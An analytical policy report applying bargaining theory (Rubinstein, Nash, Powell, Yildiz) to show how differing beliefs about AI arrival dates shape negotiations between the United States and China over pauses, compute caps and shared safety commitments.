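# How divergent beliefs about AI timelines change bargaining over international restraint

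## What is being negotiated and what the parties disagree about

Governments and AI companies have begun to discuss limits on artificial intelligence without agreeing on when the technology will become decisive. Suppose one government expects arrival (when AI becomes powerful enough to transform economies and the balance of power) in about three years, and a rival expects it in about fifteen. A mediator proposes that both stop training more powerful systems for five years. The proposal is worth different amounts to them because the first government expects the pause to include the moment that settles the contest, while the second expects to give up five years of products and research and still have about a decade left before arrival.

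Each government's timeline belief is a set of probabilities spread over future years, and "about three years" is shorthand for the middle of that distribution. The long-timeline government may still think there is, say, a one-in-ten chance of arrival during the pause, and that alone might be reason enough to want a pause.

### Pauses, compute caps and shared safety commitments

Restraint means any agreed limit on AI development. Most proposals are a pause, a compute cap, a shared safety commitment, or some mixture.

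A pause is a temporary halt to AI development. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a game-theoretic study of two rival states, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) treat it as a yes-or-no choice because they think governments decide that way. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or stops completely. The hard bargaining is over who stops first and for how long. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up too, probably within a couple of years.

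Proposals differ widely on how long restraint should last. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at practically everything) safe. They say a five-year halt might reduce the risk a lot but still not be enough. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by a forecasting group, a deal between Washington and Beijing delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the main reason not to delay much longer is that arms control deals tend to fall apart, so the parties should get what they want from this one within a decade or two.

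A compute cap limits how much computation may go into training any one model, measured in FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper threshold is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took roughly four times as much computation to train.

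However, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that models would keep improving under a cap, because developers would still find better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that, because of better algorithms, developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same level of capability, which is why their draft also restricts research. At that rate, the cap looks quite different to the two governments in the example. After three years, a training run at the limit would match one that takes 27 times as much computation today. After fifteen years, the factor would exceed 14 million. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but unless the parties also restrict research or keep lowering the cap, it will constrain little well before the event the long-timeline government has in mind.

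A common ceiling requires the side with the most chips to give up the most. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own plan.

A shared safety commitment lets development continue but binds everyone to rules about how to do it, such as common tests or outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes a version he calls "pacing". Evaluators would get employee-like access to each leading company, companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says this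 does not mean halting training. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable but asked for "speed limits" to stop AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors. The border between a strong safety commitment and a mild cap is therefore unclear, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats limits on training runs as a range from slowing down to a full stop.

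Any limit would require states to admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips, at least at first, and concede that this could leak sensitive information. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe see a deeper obstacle in their contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They argue that military and civilian AI are so intertwined that monitoring one means looking into a state's military and economic secrets generally. The leader presumably has more of these secrets to lose, so equal inspections would burden it more.

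The proposals also differ in what they offer the country that is behind. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, audit each other's data centres and raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate. Alexander notes that China has a particular reason to accept, because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Amodei would offer China much less. He wants the two countries to coordinate on safety while the United States keeps the export controls that deny Chinese companies the best chips, so China would get a safer race but stay behind.

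### Four beliefs inside the word "timelines"

Two delegations that disagree about timelines may disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, who will build it first, what effects it will have, or how fast progress will be as it approaches. The arrival date is quoted most, but it is often the least useful of these for predicting what a government will want.

Governments that agree on when advanced AI will arrive may still disagree about whether to pause its development. If two governments both expect it in three years, one that believes it will win the race and dominate the world may refuse a pause on almost any terms, while one that believes whoever builds the system will lose control of it may accept almost any terms to get a pause.

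Beliefs about what the arrival of advanced AI would do have two parts, which Roussel and colleagues measure separately. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where coming second is no loss, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control is measured relative to the value of a safe win. It has no upper limit and can exceed that value, since it would fall on the winner and the loser alike. Researchers dispute both parts. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to build human-level AI would gain a decisive advantage. On loss of control, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an AI race adds this new danger to two familiar from past arms races, being overtaken and stumbling into war.

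Who will develop advanced AI first is a separate question from when it will arrive. A government that expects it soon and expects to lose the race has reason to want a pause. A leader that expects the same date thinks its lead will last just long enough. A later date reverses much of this, because fifteen years is enough time for a laggard to build chip factories and for a leader to lose its advantage.

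The value of a small lead depends on how fast AI progresses as it nears superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues contrast a slow route, which gives states and societies time to adapt, with an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems improve their successors in a fast loop. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. A six-month lead brings some export contracts if progress stays gradual, but in an intelligence explosion it might decide the whole contest, and annual inspections would be of little use.

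People who agree that advanced AI could arrive soon still disagree about whether to hurry. In the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps sees the danger in a long period when states cannot tell how far their rivals have progressed, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. A negotiator who agrees with Kreps will concede little to secure a delay, even if they expect advanced AI soon.

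In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state's choice depends on the size of the gap between the rivals, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but not on when it would arrive. They also note that states act on their perception of these quantities, accurate or not, and Karl Mueller makes much the same point about leaders in the 2025 collection. So a mistaken belief changes a state's bargaining position as much as a correct one does.

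### The parties and the American lead

Every serious proposal includes the United States and China. Scher and colleagues make them the founding members of the council that would run their proposed agreement. They expect the two countries to bring in nearly every other state through their influence, benefits for joining and, where necessary, sanctions. Finke assumes a broader initial group, the NATO members plus China. Companies are also parties because they train the models, but they cannot settle the matter alone. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

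Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. That does not show that Beijing expects superintelligence later than Washington does, since a government can hold back for other reasons.

The most recent estimate, from the writer Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), is that American laboratories lead their Chinese counterparts by six to nine months and have roughly seven times as much computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, similarly found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

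The estimated American lead over China in AI came into question in the summer of 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) claimed the lead was gone. The evidence was mostly public rankings in which Kimi beat the best American models at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government evaluators, found it significantly below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks. CAISI had earlier placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported. By September the policy scholar Samm Sacks was calling the gap "narrow and fragile" in Associated Press' *As the world debates the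 risks of AI* (2026).

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring the gap between American and Chinese models in different units. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), puts the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one. Models released months apart can score within a few points of each other, so gaps of 2.7 per cent and seven months can both be right. The estimate of six to nine months is more useful for bargaining because it indicates roughly how long a leader could stop before losing its lead.

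In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap that matters is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. China develops some of its AI capability itself and derives some from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the American share is large, an American slowdown would also slow China, and the United States would lose less by stopping first than the current gap in months suggests.

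Timeline beliefs also change how much the lead is worth to each government. Seven months is about a fifth of the remaining time for a government that expects advanced AI in three years, but less than a twentieth for one that expects it in fifteen. The government with the shorter timeline will want a great deal in return for giving up such a lead, and a rival with the longer timeline may not see why.

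### What a deal has to beat

Bargaining theorists start from each party's disagreement payoff, which is what it expects to get if the talks fail for good. A leader that expects to win a safe race has a high disagreement payoff and can reject most offers. The payoff is low for a laggard that expects to lose within three years, and for any party that expects the race to end in catastrophe.

The surplus is the value of a deal minus the sum of the two disagreement payoffs. Suppose, for illustration, that a verified pause is worth 100 to the two governments together, and that without it one expects 50 and the other 30. The surplus is 20, so the governments can divide the 100 in a way that leaves each better off than it expects to be without a deal. If both grow more confident about the race and expect 70 and 40, their disagreement payoffs add up to 110. The surplus is then negative, and no division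 of the 100 would lead both to sign.

A concession is a less favorable term that a party accepts to get the deal. A leader might accept a lower cap or stop earlier than its rival, and a laggard might admit more inspectors than it would like. Each concession moves part of the surplus to the other side.

Expecting advanced AI sooner could make a government concede more or demand more. If it expects arrival in three years, a year of talks uses up a third of that time, while a rival with a longer timeline feels less urgency. Believing in a high yearly chance of arrival works much like impatience, which would suggest that the short-timeline government should settle quickly and on poorer terms. But it also thinks that this may be the last agreement anyone signs before arrival. Because it doesn't expect a chance to tighten the terms later, it has reason to insist on a strict cap and intrusive inspection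 now. If it believes it is winning, it may not want a deal at all.

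## Bargaining theory on patience and who gets the better terms

Bargaining theory can explain when a short timeline leads a government to concede more and when to demand more.

The survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) recounts that economists used to attribute the outcome of a negotiation to a vague "bargaining ability". In 1950, the mathematician John Nash instead assumed fully rational bargainers, whose shares depend on their attitudes to risk and on what each gets if they fail to agree. But Nash did not model the offers themselves, so his theory left out the losses from delay.

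### Why patience pays

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) sets out an explicit bargaining procedure. Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer one round later. This can continue forever, but a share is worth less the later it comes. A discount factor measures this loss, so a player with a factor of 0.9 values a share next round at 90 per cent of the same share now.

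Rubinstein also rules out bluffs. A player may announce a final offer, but the other side ignores the announcement unless the player would want to stick to it when the time came.

Suppose player A has a discount factor of 0.9 and player B, who is more patient, has 0.95. Let x be A's share when A proposes and y its share when B proposes. B has no reason to offer A more than A could get by refusing and proposing next round, so y = 0.9x. By the same reasoning, A leaves B only what B could get by waiting, so 1 − x = 0.95 × (1 − y). These give x = 0.345 and y = 0.310, so A gets about a third of the total, and slightly more if it proposes first. In general, if the discount factors are δ_A and δ_B, A's share as first proposer is (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A δ_B).

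No other division is possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof. Let M be the largest share that A could get as proposer. When B proposes, A will accept anything above δ_A M, so B can secure about 1 − δ_A M. By refusing A's opening offer, B can therefore secure at least δ_B (1 − δ_A M), so M is at most 1 − δ_B (1 − δ_A M). Rearranging shows that A can get at most the share given by the formula above, and the same argument applied to A's smallest possible share shows that A gets at least that much.

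The faster the players can reply to each other, the less it matters who goes first, and the closer A's share gets to ρ_B / (ρ_A + ρ_B), where ρ_A and ρ_B are the players' yearly discount rates. A party that discounts at 10 per cent a year against a rival's 5 per cent therefore gets about a third. Binmore and colleagues show more generally that a player who becomes more patient never does worse.

The players in this model settle immediately, and A accepts a small share because both sides can work out how much A would lose by waiting. Patience can therefore affect the terms of a deal even when the deal is quick.

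However, the form of the cost matters a great deal. Rubinstein proved that if each round costs a player a fixed sum instead of a fraction of its slice, the first proposer takes the whole pie when its cost is lower than its rival's, however small the difference. When its cost is higher, it keeps only an amount equal to the rival's cost per round. The proportional version better describes a government worried about arrival, because what it stands to lose by waiting grows with the size of the deal.

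### Talks that may break down

Players also have a reason to settle quickly if an outside event may end the talks. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares this risk of breakdown with impatience and finds that each leads to a version of Nash's solution. In the breakdown version, the players do not mind waiting, but every refusal carries the same small probability that the talks collapse and leave each side with a fixed payoff. If both care only about expected value, they split the surplus equally. In the earlier example, where a pause was worth 100 and the governments expected 50 and 30 without it, they would get 60 and 40.

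The 1989 survey combines patience and breakdown risk. If the talks break down at a rate λ per year and the sides discount at ρ_A and ρ_B, each side's bargaining power is 1 / (λ + ρ), using its own ρ. As λ grows, the difference in patience matters less. With discount rates of 10 per cent for A and 5 per cent for B and no breakdown risk, A gets a third of the surplus. With a breakdown rate of one in three per year, A gets 47 per cent.

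Both governments in that calculation use the same λ, so a shared belief that arrival is near would push them towards an even split of the surplus, whatever their ordinary patience. The survey does not cover negotiations between a government that expects arrival in three years and one that expects it in fifteen.

### From a date to a discount rate

A timeline belief implies a hazard rate, the chance per year that transformative AI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. If the hazard rate is constant, it equals one divided by the average wait, so an average wait of three years means a rate of 1/3 per year, and fifteen years means 1/15. A gap this wide is realistic, since *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists published dates for transformative AI that range from 2027 to 2047.

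Growiec and Prettner also multiply the ordinary discount factor by the probability that humanity is still alive at each date. If the yearly risk of extinction is constant, this is the same as adding that risk to the discount rate. The risk of arrival has the same effect on the value of anything arrival would wipe out, so a party discounts such things at r + h, where r is its ordinary impatience and h is the hazard rate it believes in. According to *Why wait?* (2026), a study of waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, the risk of being unable to collect a reward later is the most important reason to discount it.

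With ordinary impatience of 3 per cent, the short-timeline party, A, discounts at about 36 per cent a year and the long-timeline party, B, at about 10 per cent.

The analysis below is original to this report. It gives each side its own hazard rate in the model that Binmore and colleagues describe. A deal is worth 1 in total. If arrival comes before a deal, A expects to get w_A and B expects w_B, on the same scale.

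Suppose the talks go on forever without success. A will get w_A at some unknown date, and discounting for the wait gives its disagreement payoff:

d_A = h_A w_A / (r + h_A)

The expression for B is the same, with B's own values. The fraction h / (r + h) is 0.917 for A and 0.690 for B. It is lower for B because B expects to wait longer.

Suppose A could have a share s today but waits a little instead. It loses interest at a rate of r × s per year. It also faces a risk, at rate h_A, that arrival leaves it with w_A instead of s. Together these losses are r × s + h_A × (s − w_A), which simplifies to (r + h_A) × (s − d_A). B, whose share is 1 − s, loses (r + h_B) × (1 − s − d_B).

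In Rubinstein's game every offer leaves the other side just indifferent to waiting one more round. So A's share when it proposes exceeds its share when B proposes by exactly A's loss from one round of waiting. B gains whatever A gives up, so the same difference must also equal B's loss. The two losses are therefore equal, and when offers come quickly only one value of s is left:

A's share = d_A + [(r + h_B) / (2r + h_A + h_B)] × (1 − d_A − d_B)

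A gets its disagreement payoff plus a share of the surplus, and that share is smaller the sooner A expects arrival relative to B. The table uses r = 3 per cent and assumes that A expects arrival in three years and B in fifteen, except in the last row.

| Case | w_A | w_B | d_A | d_B | Surplus | A's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival destroys the value for both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 21% |
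| A expects to win | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 66% |
| A fears catastrophe | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 30% |
| A expects to win, and B also expects arrival in three years | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.37 | −0.01 | No deal |

In the first case, only patience matters, and A does badly. In the second, A still gives up about four-fifths of the surplus, but the surplus is so small that A's share is nearly all disagreement payoff.

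If A expected arrival in fifteen years, as B does, it would get 50 per cent in the first case, 60 in the second and 43 in the third. Expecting arrival sooner therefore lowers A's share by 29 percentage points when arrival is ruinous for everyone and by 13 when A alone is very pessimistic, but raises it by 6 when A thinks it will win.

The formula can be rearranged to explain the pattern:

A's share = [h_A w_A + h_B (1 − w_B) + 2r × ½] / (h_A + h_B + 2r)

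This is a weighted average of what A expects from arrival, what B expects arrival to leave for A, and an even split. The hazard rates are the weights, so the side that expects arrival sooner pulls the terms towards what it expects arrival to bring. A shorter timeline therefore improves a party's terms if that party expects more from arrival than the deal would otherwise give it, and worsens them if it expects less.

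### When the other side's doubt makes the deal possible

In the last row of the table, A and B together expect 1.1 from arrival, which is more than the deal is worth, so at least one of them is too hopeful. There is still room for a deal while B thinks arrival is far away, because B then places little present value on what it expects to gain. If B comes to share A's date, their combined disagreement payoff rises to 1.01 and there is no longer room for a deal.

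I would not rely on the conclusion that no deal is possible, because it requires both hazard rates to be above 0.30 when r is 3 per cent. If r is 4 per cent, the payoffs sum to about 0.98. If "three years" is the median date instead of the average, the hazard is 0.23 and they sum to about 0.97. In either case a deal is still possible, though with little surplus. The direction of the effect is more robust. When two parties are jointly overconfident, agreeing on an early date shrinks the surplus. If their expectations add up to 1 or less, agreeing on an early date can never make a deal impossible.

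Whether A should try to convince B that arrival is near depends on what A expects arrival to bring. Persuading B raises A's share from 21 to 50 per cent if arrival would ruin both, and from 30 to 41 per cent if only A fears catastrophe. If A expects to win, persuading B would prevent a deal, though A may not mind.

### Walking out and forcing the issue

The analysis so far assumes that both governments keep racing while they talk, until the arrival of advanced AI interrupts them. Suppose instead that both stop development during the talks, and a government races only if it walks out. Racing is then an outside option, and Binmore and colleagues explain that outside options work differently from breakdown. An outside option has no effect unless it is worth more than the player would get by staying, in which case the player gets exactly its value. If both players' options are worth more than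 staying, there is no agreement.

If two equally patient players divide a pie worth 1 and one has an outside option worth 0.4, they still split the pie evenly, because a threat to leave for 0.4 is not credible when staying brings 0.5. If the outside option is worth 0.6, its owner gets 0.6. If the 0.6 were instead a breakdown payoff, that player would get 0.8, because the players would split the remaining 0.4 equally.

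This gives a short-timeline party that fears catastrophe a strong reason to want a standstill before serious talks begin. During a standstill the hazard of arrival is gone, so both sides discount at 3 per cent again. If A fears catastrophe, it would get half of the deal instead of 30 per cent. If A expects to win, it would get about 64 per cent, the value of walking out, instead of the 66 per cent it gets while the race continues. B loses from a standstill in the first case and gains a little in the second, so I expect much of the bargaining to be over the interim terms.

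These results depend on the bargaining rules. Shaked found that if a player can leave as soon as its offer is refused, as in a telephone deal, a threat that an offer is final may or may not be credible, and several outcomes become possible. Binmore and colleagues call it "worrying" that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached very different conclusions about outside options in a similar model.

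Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, considers a harsher option, in which either side can try to impose a settlement by force. The side that tries gets the whole pie with probability p and nothing otherwise. Both sides suffer losses either way, and each knows the size of its own but only the range of the other's.

Powell calls a bargainer dissatisfied if it would rather force the issue than take what ordinary bargaining offers. Since force is costly, at most one side can be dissatisfied. The satisfied side in effect makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the dissatisfied side accepts it or forces the issue. A more generous offer leaves the satisfied side with less but is more likely to be accepted.

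Suppose A would win a race with probability 0.7, and B knows only that A's cost of racing is between 0.05 and 0.25, with every value equally likely. B's own cost is 0.1. B's best offer to A is about 0.63 of the stakes, which A refuses one time in eight. If B knew A's cost exactly, it would offer just enough that A would never refuse. If A's chance of winning were only 0.5, A would have no reason to force the issue.

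Scholars of war had long argued over whether an even or a lopsided balance of power is safer. In Powell's model, neither is safe in itself. Talks cannot fail if force is expected to produce the same division as bargaining. For risk-neutral parties, the chance of failure rises or stays the same as the two divisions move apart.

A leader with a short timeline is therefore a worrying case. It expects today's lead to decide the contest, so it rates its chance of winning highly, but its impatience means it would get little from negotiations. Powell finds danger in this kind of gap between what a party could take and what talks would give it, though he gives both sides the same discount factor, so applying his finding to unequal timelines goes beyond his model.

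Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of catastrophe does not make the threat to race less credible. In Tan's model, two rivals decide when to deploy, and a catastrophe hurts the leader and the follower equally. That harm therefore cancels out when each rival compares going first with going second, however patient the rivals are. So a government that dreads the race may accept poor terms to avoid it and still race if the talks fail. The result depends on the follower getting almost nothing and on the race already being under way.

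### Does expecting AI make people impatient?

Most research on how AI expectations affect patience concerns savers and bond markets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect either very fast growth or extinction will save less, because they expect either to be richer later anyway or not to be alive to spend the money. This should raise long-term interest rates.

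Their simplest equation sets the real interest rate equal to a rate of pure impatience plus expected consumption growth divided by a measure of how willing people are to shift spending over time. With impatience of 1 per cent and a standard value of 1 for that measure, growth of 1 per cent implies an interest rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent implies 31 per cent. Extinction risk adds to the impatience term, as it does in Growiec and Prettner's welfare calculations.

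Market evidence points the other way. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

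In the model Chow and colleagues use, falling yields would mean that investors expect slower growth, or think extinction or extreme abundance less likely, which is a strange reaction to faster AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi's other explanations are that AI may move wealth to people who save more, or make government debt safer by improving the government's finances. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of the economist Caleb Maresca's model, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

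I take this as a reason not to infer a government's patience from bond prices. It is a weaker objection to the effective discount rate itself, which depends on what one party believes it will lose if advanced AI arrives first, whereas a bond yield reflects the beliefs, wealth and worries of millions of investors.

The models also reveal little about people with different beliefs. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households save heavily to secure a larger share of future AI labour, which drives up interest rates but leaves everyone's relative share unchanged. The paper leaves differing beliefs about the probability of transformative AI arriving to later work.

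It is also unclear whose patience counts. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the decisive choices will be made by a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, who may be unusually willing to run existential risks. Such a leader has a high w in the formula, so a short timeline would make them demand more, even if most of their citizens would gladly pay for a pause.

### Where the formula is weakest

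A constant hazard rate is convenient but describes most forecasts poorly. If B expects arrival in fifteen years on average, a constant rate implies a 28 per cent chance of arrival within five years. The long-timeline government described earlier put that chance at one in ten, which implies a hazard of only 2.1 per cent a year for now. If the hazard stayed that low, A's share in the case where arrival ruins both would fall from 21 to 12 per cent. But B presumably expects its hazard to rise later, and because both sides can foresee that B will become less patient, A should get somewhat more than 12 per cent. An average date is therefore not enough to predict the terms, and the near-term probabilities matter more.

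A constant rate also implies that a government expecting arrival in three years will, after three uneventful years, still expect it to be three years away. Real governments would revise their estimates, and a government that expects its rival to do so may prefer to wait.

The formula also assumes that each side knows what the other believes, but governments have reasons to hide their beliefs. If A fears arrival, it would like to look relaxed about the date. If it expects to win, it would like B to think that A is certain arrival is close. Experts could not easily settle the matter by measurement because, as *Why wait?* notes, measured discount rates are hard to pin down and predict behaviour poorly outside the laboratory. Powell's example suggests that uncertainty about the other side's position makes some talks fail that would otherwise have succeeded. The economist Muhamet Yildiz has shown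 that excessive optimism about one's future bargaining position can delay agreement even when each side knows what the other believes.

The assumption I trust least is that the parties are dividing a single good that can be split into shares of any size. Roussel and colleagues treat a pause as a yes-or-no choice, and a compute cap may in practice be limited to a few levels. Binmore and colleagues point out that if a dollar must be split into whole cents and both players have the same discount factor, above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. This is because a player then loses less than one cent by waiting a round, and one cent is the smallest possible concession, so each side can credibly hold out for whatever it was expecting.

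The problem gets worse with coarser terms. Suppose the smallest change to a cap is worth a tenth of the whole deal. Even at its discount rate of 36 per cent, A loses less than that by waiting a round if offers come more often than about every three and a half months. For B, the threshold is about thirteen months. Diplomats usually reply faster than either, so precedent or an obvious round number might settle the terms, and patience might matter little.

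Most agreements also cover several things at once, and the two sides will value them differently. If the agreement does not change the date of arrival, A thinks there is a 37 per cent chance that arrival will still be in the future after three years, and B thinks there is an 82 per cent chance. A benefit that starts in year four, and that arrival would cancel, is therefore worth more than twice as much to B as to A. A could get the strict limits it wants now in return for giving B the looser limits or shared technology it wants later, and both would think they had got the better of the bargain. The formula leaves this out because it fixes the value of a deal at 1 for both sides.

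Finally, bargaining over international restraint involves more than two parties. In Shaked's three-player version of Rubinstein's game, all three players must approve a split, and any division can be an equilibrium as long as each player values a share next round at least half as much as the same share now. Washington and Beijing bargaining alone might come close to the two-player result, but once a third state or a group of companies has a veto, relative patience no longer determines who gets what.

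## Bargaining theory on why open disagreement delays a deal

In the previous section's formula, two governments sign at once if a deal has a surplus and never sign if it has none. But real negotiations often take years and end in a deal that the parties could have signed at the start. The traditional explanation is overconfidence. If each side thinks it will do better later, no terms can satisfy both today. Muhamet Yildiz and others have found that overconfidence delays a deal only when the parties expect something to resolve their disagreement.

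### Optimism and common priors

Optimism is the sum of the shares that the two sides expect to get later, minus one, so it does not identify which side is wrong. It is 0.5 if Washington and Beijing each expect 0.75, and 0.2 if one expects 0.9 and the other 0.3.

In the models below, each side knows what the other believes and still disagrees. Most game theory rules this out by assuming a common prior, which means the parties start from the same probabilities and differ only because they have seen different evidence. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if such parties' estimates are common knowledge (each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), the estimates must be equal.

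Forecasters who have read the same AI research still give very different dates, so a common prior looks like a poor assumption. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz uses a theorem of David Freedman's to defend dropping that assumption. When evidence can take infinitely many forms, two people's beliefs converge only in exceptional cases, however much evidence they share. Yildiz thinks this describes people's general experience of the world, but that evidence on a narrow question, such as who has the stronger bargaining position in one negotiation, may make their beliefs converge. AI timelines seem to fall between these two cases.

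### Why lasting optimism does not delay a deal

*Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) starts with two people dividing a dollar that is worth 1 today, less tomorrow (say 0.70) and nothing after that. Each is certain that they will make tomorrow's offer, which the other would have to accept. Each therefore expects 0.70 from waiting. One dollar cannot give them 1.40 between them, so they do not agree today.

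Now suppose the dollar lasts two more days, losing 30 per cent of its value each day, and both sides stay just as confident. They will not agree on the third day, because each will be sure of taking everything on the fourth. The fourth day's dollar is worth 0.49 on the second day, so whoever makes the second day's offer must give the other 0.49 and can keep only 0.51, which is worth 0.36 on the first day. Each side expects to get that 0.36, and the two shares add up to less than a dollar, so they agree immediately.

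If the other side will still be stubborn tomorrow, a side can expect to gain little by waiting. Yildiz proves that if both sides know that their optimism will last long enough, they agree immediately.

The theorem covers optimism about shares in a future agreement, but not optimism about what a party could take without the other's consent. Yildiz gives an example in which two players who are each sure of a valuable outside option never agree. A government that expects to win the AI race believes it has such an option. Because it does not need its rival to sign anything, the rival's stubbornness does not lower its expectations.

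Yildiz also considers parties who disagree only about how likely the talks are to break down, with breakdown leaving both with nothing. This case is the closest to a pure disagreement about timelines, and it never causes delay. Each side acts on its own estimate, and the outcome is the same as in Rubinstein's game with two different discount rates. If the arrival of advanced AI would ruin everyone, a government that expects it in three years and one that expects it in fifteen should sign immediately, with their disagreement affecting only the terms.

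There are exceptions, though they look minor. Ortner (2012), in *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, lets the value of the deal grow, as the value of a pause might if inspection technology improved. Suppose a deal is worth 0.85 now, has an even chance each year of rising to 1 for good, and loses 10 per cent of its value with each year of waiting. Signing now is better, but two parties who are each sure of making next year's offer will wait, because together they value waiting at 0.86. This inefficiency disappears as offers become more frequent. With three or more parties, lasting optimism can also cause delay, according to the survey *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010), but the resulting loss also shrinks as offers become more frequent.

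### Waiting for the other side to learn

Delay becomes a serious problem when the parties expect to learn. A party that believes it has the stronger bargaining position must also believe that events will probably show this. If the other side is open to persuasion, the party has reason to wait until the evidence convinces them to accept worse terms. The other side reasons the same way, so both wait.

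In *Waiting to Persuade*, a side's bargaining power is its chance of making the next offer, and both sides revise their estimates of it as they see who gets to make offers. They learn quickly at first and more slowly as experience accumulates. They always agree on a particular date, never earlier, and both can work out that date on the first day. By then they still disagree about bargaining power, but they are learning too slowly for more waiting to be worthwhile.

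Suppose optimism starts at 0.5 and halves in the first year. A government that expects arrival in fifteen years has an effective discount rate of 9.7 per cent a year. If both sides discount at that rate, Yildiz's bounds put the deal between about four and fifteen months away, when optimism will still be between 0.2 and 0.4. If both expect arrival in three years, the rate is 36.3 per cent and they settle within about two months, so a shared short timeline leaves less time for persuasion.

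Firmer beliefs also shorten the delay. At the 9.7 per cent rate, the parties sign at once if their optimism would take more than about five years to halve. A negotiator facing a stalemate might therefore do better to convince each side that the other will never change its mind than to promise new evidence.

### What a month without arrival should teach

Each month that passes without advanced AI arriving is evidence for longer timelines. Suppose governments A and B both consider two theories, a fast one in which AI has a one-in-three chance of arriving each year and a slow one in which the chance is one in fifteen. A gives the fast theory a probability of 90 per cent and B gives it 10 per cent. By Bayes' rule, each month without arrival multiplies both governments' odds on the fast theory by about 0.98.

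The two sides' beliefs converge slowly. After a quiet year, A gives the fast theory a probability of 87 per cent and B gives it 8 per cent. After three quiet years, A's original forecast may look refuted, but A is still at 80 per cent and B is at 5. A's confidence is reasonable because even under the fast theory, three quiet years had a 37 per cent chance of occurring.

With a different forecast, quiet years could make A more anxious. Suppose A spreads an 80 per cent chance of arrival evenly over the next three years and leaves 20 per cent for later. The chance of arrival within twelve months is then 27 per cent at the start, 36 per cent after one quiet year and 57 per cent after two. If the third year is also quiet, A's urgency falls sharply.

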